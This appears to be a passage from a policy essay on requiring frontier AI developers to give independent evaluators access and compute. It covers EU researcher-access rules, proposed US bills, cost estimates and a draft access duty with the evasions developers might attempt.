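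A national regulator in the country where the company is based, often Ireland, decides which researchers qualify. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The company then has 15 days to object, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must also suggest another way to meet the request.

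The results so far are mostly about public data, such as posts that anyone can see, which Article 40 covers separately. In October 2025 the European Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading account badges, a poor advertising database, and terms that prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. The fine came two years after the Commission opened its case, and an AI developer would have replaced its models several times in that period.

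The route to internal data opened only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Researchers have had little more than a year to apply, get the data and publish, so it is too early to judge the route by the research it has produced. But the timetable is already a concern, because the regulator has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to decide whether to send a request to the company, and at the current pace the length of software task that frontier models can handle doubles in that time.

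Article 40 covers access to information, but a similar rule for AI would also have to guarantee computing capacity. A social media researcher can study a file of old posts on a university computer, while an AI evaluator has to get new outputs from a model, usually by running it on the developer's chips.

### What the American bills would require

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

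Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

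The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to admit evaluators, but the evaluators would work for the government. They could probably see more than METR can, since a company could not threaten to end the arrangement. A change of administration could still weaken their work, which is a reason to give independent teams access too. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of software tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it could be 32 times as long by then.

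### What 20 investigations a year would cost

If regulators wanted 20 two-month investigations a year at METR's estimate of $10 million each, the credits would cost $200 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for developers that together earn $100 billion a year. It is also 2.4 times the $84 million minimum annual budget that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends for the US government's CAISI.

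The real cost to the developers depends on whether their chips would otherwise sit idle. Let *p* be the list price of an investigation, *c* the incremental cost of serving it, and *f* the fraction of its computing that displaces paying customers. The cost to the developer is then

c + f × (p − c)

If the mark-up is half the list price, *c* is $5 million.

| Share of the work that displaces paying customers | One investigation | Twenty a year | Share of $100 billion |
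|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $100 million | 0.10% |
| Half | $7.5 million | $150 million | 0.15% |
| All | $10 million | $200 million | 0.20% |

The cost could be higher if the work displaced research instead of customers. Gan points out that Anthropic keeps a large share of its compute for research even though it has more demand than it can serve, which suggests that it values that research above the revenue it gives up. If it valued research time at 1.5 times the list price (an invented figure), 20 investigations that displaced only research would cost $300 million.

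Staff would add little to the total cost. Assigning six people to each investigation for two months would take 20 person-years, or about $6 million at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Finding enough skilled people would be harder than paying them.

### Comparing this with developers' own safety research

Gan uses Anthropic's filings and other publications to show how the company divides its compute. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, at most 27% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers, and the rest covered research, model development, internal use and free users. During one week in 2026, about 6% of research compute went to safety.

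Anthropic's safety compute would cost about $970 million a year if all compute not used to serve paying customers counted as research, and about $670 million if research used only half of all compute. If five companies shared the 20 investigations equally, Anthropic's four would have an incremental cost of $20 million, which is 2% to 3% of what it spends on safety compute and about 0.1% of what it spends on all compute. These figures are rough because the 6% is based on best-effort labels for a single week and Anthropic's spending has risen since.

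Gan mainly asks where extra compute for safety research should come from. In the model, a developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and develops an extremely capable AI in 18 months. A regulator can move compute to safety research from either of the other uses. Taking it from customers gives them worse service now, while taking it from capability research delays better models but gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability.

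Under Gan's baseline assumptions, a developer loses less by taking compute from capability research than from customers if research uses more than about 64% of its compute. Anthropic's 73% is above that threshold, but it includes free users, so the true research share could be below 64%. This suggests that a developer should be free to serve evaluators with chips from its research clusters instead of rationing customers further. In the model, each percentage point taken from research delays the 18-month endpoint by 0.11 months, so taking 0.1% would delay it by only about eight hours.

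The model also implies that evaluators' extra compute would do little by itself. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Increasing safety compute by 2% would speed up learning by about 0.5%. Developers could easily supply that much extra compute themselves, so the case for outside evaluators has to rest on their independence.

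Timing matters more in the model. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the risk levels illustrate that group's judgement and are not estimates. Spending a constant 14.8% of compute on safety, paid for by customers, lowers the risk to 58%. Spending more of the safety compute early, at the same cost to customers, lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early gives protection from then on. This is a good argument for evaluators to build tools and train staff now. It is a weaker argument for early investigations, since findings about one model may not apply to the next.

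Gan notes that the White House Accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research. Even if it did, an auditor would struggle to check it, because Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An access duty should therefore require developers to record how much compute goes to customers, capability research, safety research and outside evaluators.

### A model duty to admit evaluators

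The draft below assumes that a levy pays for the work and a public body runs the scheme.

| Term | Main choice | Draft rule | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Does the developer or a public body choose? | The public body approves teams that are independent of developers, disclose their funding and pass a security check | Developers support friendly teams until these dominate the list |
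| Which models | Released models only, or internal ones too? | Any frontier model that the company has released or used internally for 30 days | Renaming versions so that none reaches 30 days |
| Depth of access | A fixed list, or what the question requires? | What the question requires, up to the access of a senior employee | Claiming that records don't exist |
| Capacity | A number of tokens or a share of compute? | 0.1% of the developer's compute over a year, with peaks of 1% | Slowing evaluators down at busy times |
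| Price | List price, cost or free? | Incremental cost, and never more than the best-treated customer pays | Counting research and overheads as incremental cost |
| Queue | First come, first served, or by risk? | The public body ranks requests by risk, and access starts within 20 business days | Asking endless questions about an application |
| Publication | Does the developer approve reports or only get notice? | 30 business days' notice, with redactions only in listed categories | Calling everything a trade secret |
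| Security tier | One standard for everyone, or several? | Stricter controls for more dangerous access | Putting every request in the strictest tier |
| Appeal | Courts or a technical panel? | A panel rules within 10 business days | Appealing every decision |
| Penalty | A fixed fine or a share of revenue? | A daily fine based on revenue | Treating the fine as a business expense |

The public body could limit favouritism by assigning approved teams to developers at random within each speciality, as was done with auditors in the Gujarat experiment. It should exclude teams funded by a competing developer, because they could use their access to spy for it. It can't exclude everyone who has ever worked for a developer or accepted free credits, because too few experienced evaluators would remain. University groups that can't afford strong security could work in a developer's office or a secure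 room run by the public body.

Defining a frontier model by its training compute would make the rule easy to check, but the threshold would soon be outdated because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. A simpler rule is to cover each large developer's three most capable models. To stop developers from restarting the 30 days by renaming a model, the period should start when employees first use any version for real work, and later versions should not restart it. Testers would then often begin before a release without the law having to delay it.

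The access terms should let evaluators ask exploratory questions, so that they don't have to justify each one in advance, as METR did in its spring assessment. A developer should have to keep its agents' logs for at least a year, so that it can't block a request for them by deleting them. A standard contract would also save time. METR thanked the four companies' staff for working on that assessment with "no established template".

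Setting capacity as a percentage is fair because a developer with a tenth of Anthropic's compute would owe a tenth as much. At Anthropic's second-quarter rate of spending, 0.1% is worth about $22 million a year, enough for four large investigations at incremental cost. The smaller developer would owe $2.2 million, less than half the cost of one investigation, so evaluators would have to do smaller studies there or buy more capacity through the levy. Developers should record the speed each evaluator gets, minute by minute, because a yearly average can hide a slowdown during the few days that matter.

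The regulator can use the price ceiling to check for inflated cost claims. If a developer sells batch requests at half price, for example, it can't plausibly say that similar work for evaluators costs more than that. Large customers often negotiate secret discounts, so the regulator would need to see those contracts.

Ranking by risk makes sense for most of the queue, but the public body may overlook unfashionable questions. It could therefore assign four of the 20 places by lottery among qualified applicants who ranked too low to get a place. The law could limit a developer to one round of questions about each application to prevent stalling.

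An independent person should rule on disputed redactions, and the regulator should get the full report. Evaluators should also mark the conclusions that depend on evidence they can't publish. METR tried to do this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed a report by Anthropic. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's report had no redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. A rule that covered only redactions would not have applied to that evidence.

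Ordinary API access should require only normal account security, while fine-tuning and use without safeguards should happen on the developer's premises. Weights should not leave the company. A developer that wants a stricter security tier should have to name the specific danger, and the public body should publish how often each developer asks for one.

Access should continue during an appeal unless the panel finds a specific and serious security risk. Otherwise a developer could win by appealing, because the model might be obsolete before the ruling. Having one national panel would also prevent developers from doing what AT&T did to MCI, when it sent their dispute to 49 state commissions.

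The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily revenue while it continues to disobey. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the daily maximum would be about $6.8 million. Refusing for a month would cost about $200 million, the same as the credits for all 20 investigations. A single fine the size of the one on X would be less than 0.3% of that developer's annual revenue, and the developer might willingly pay it to keep evaluators from examining a model that could embarrass it.
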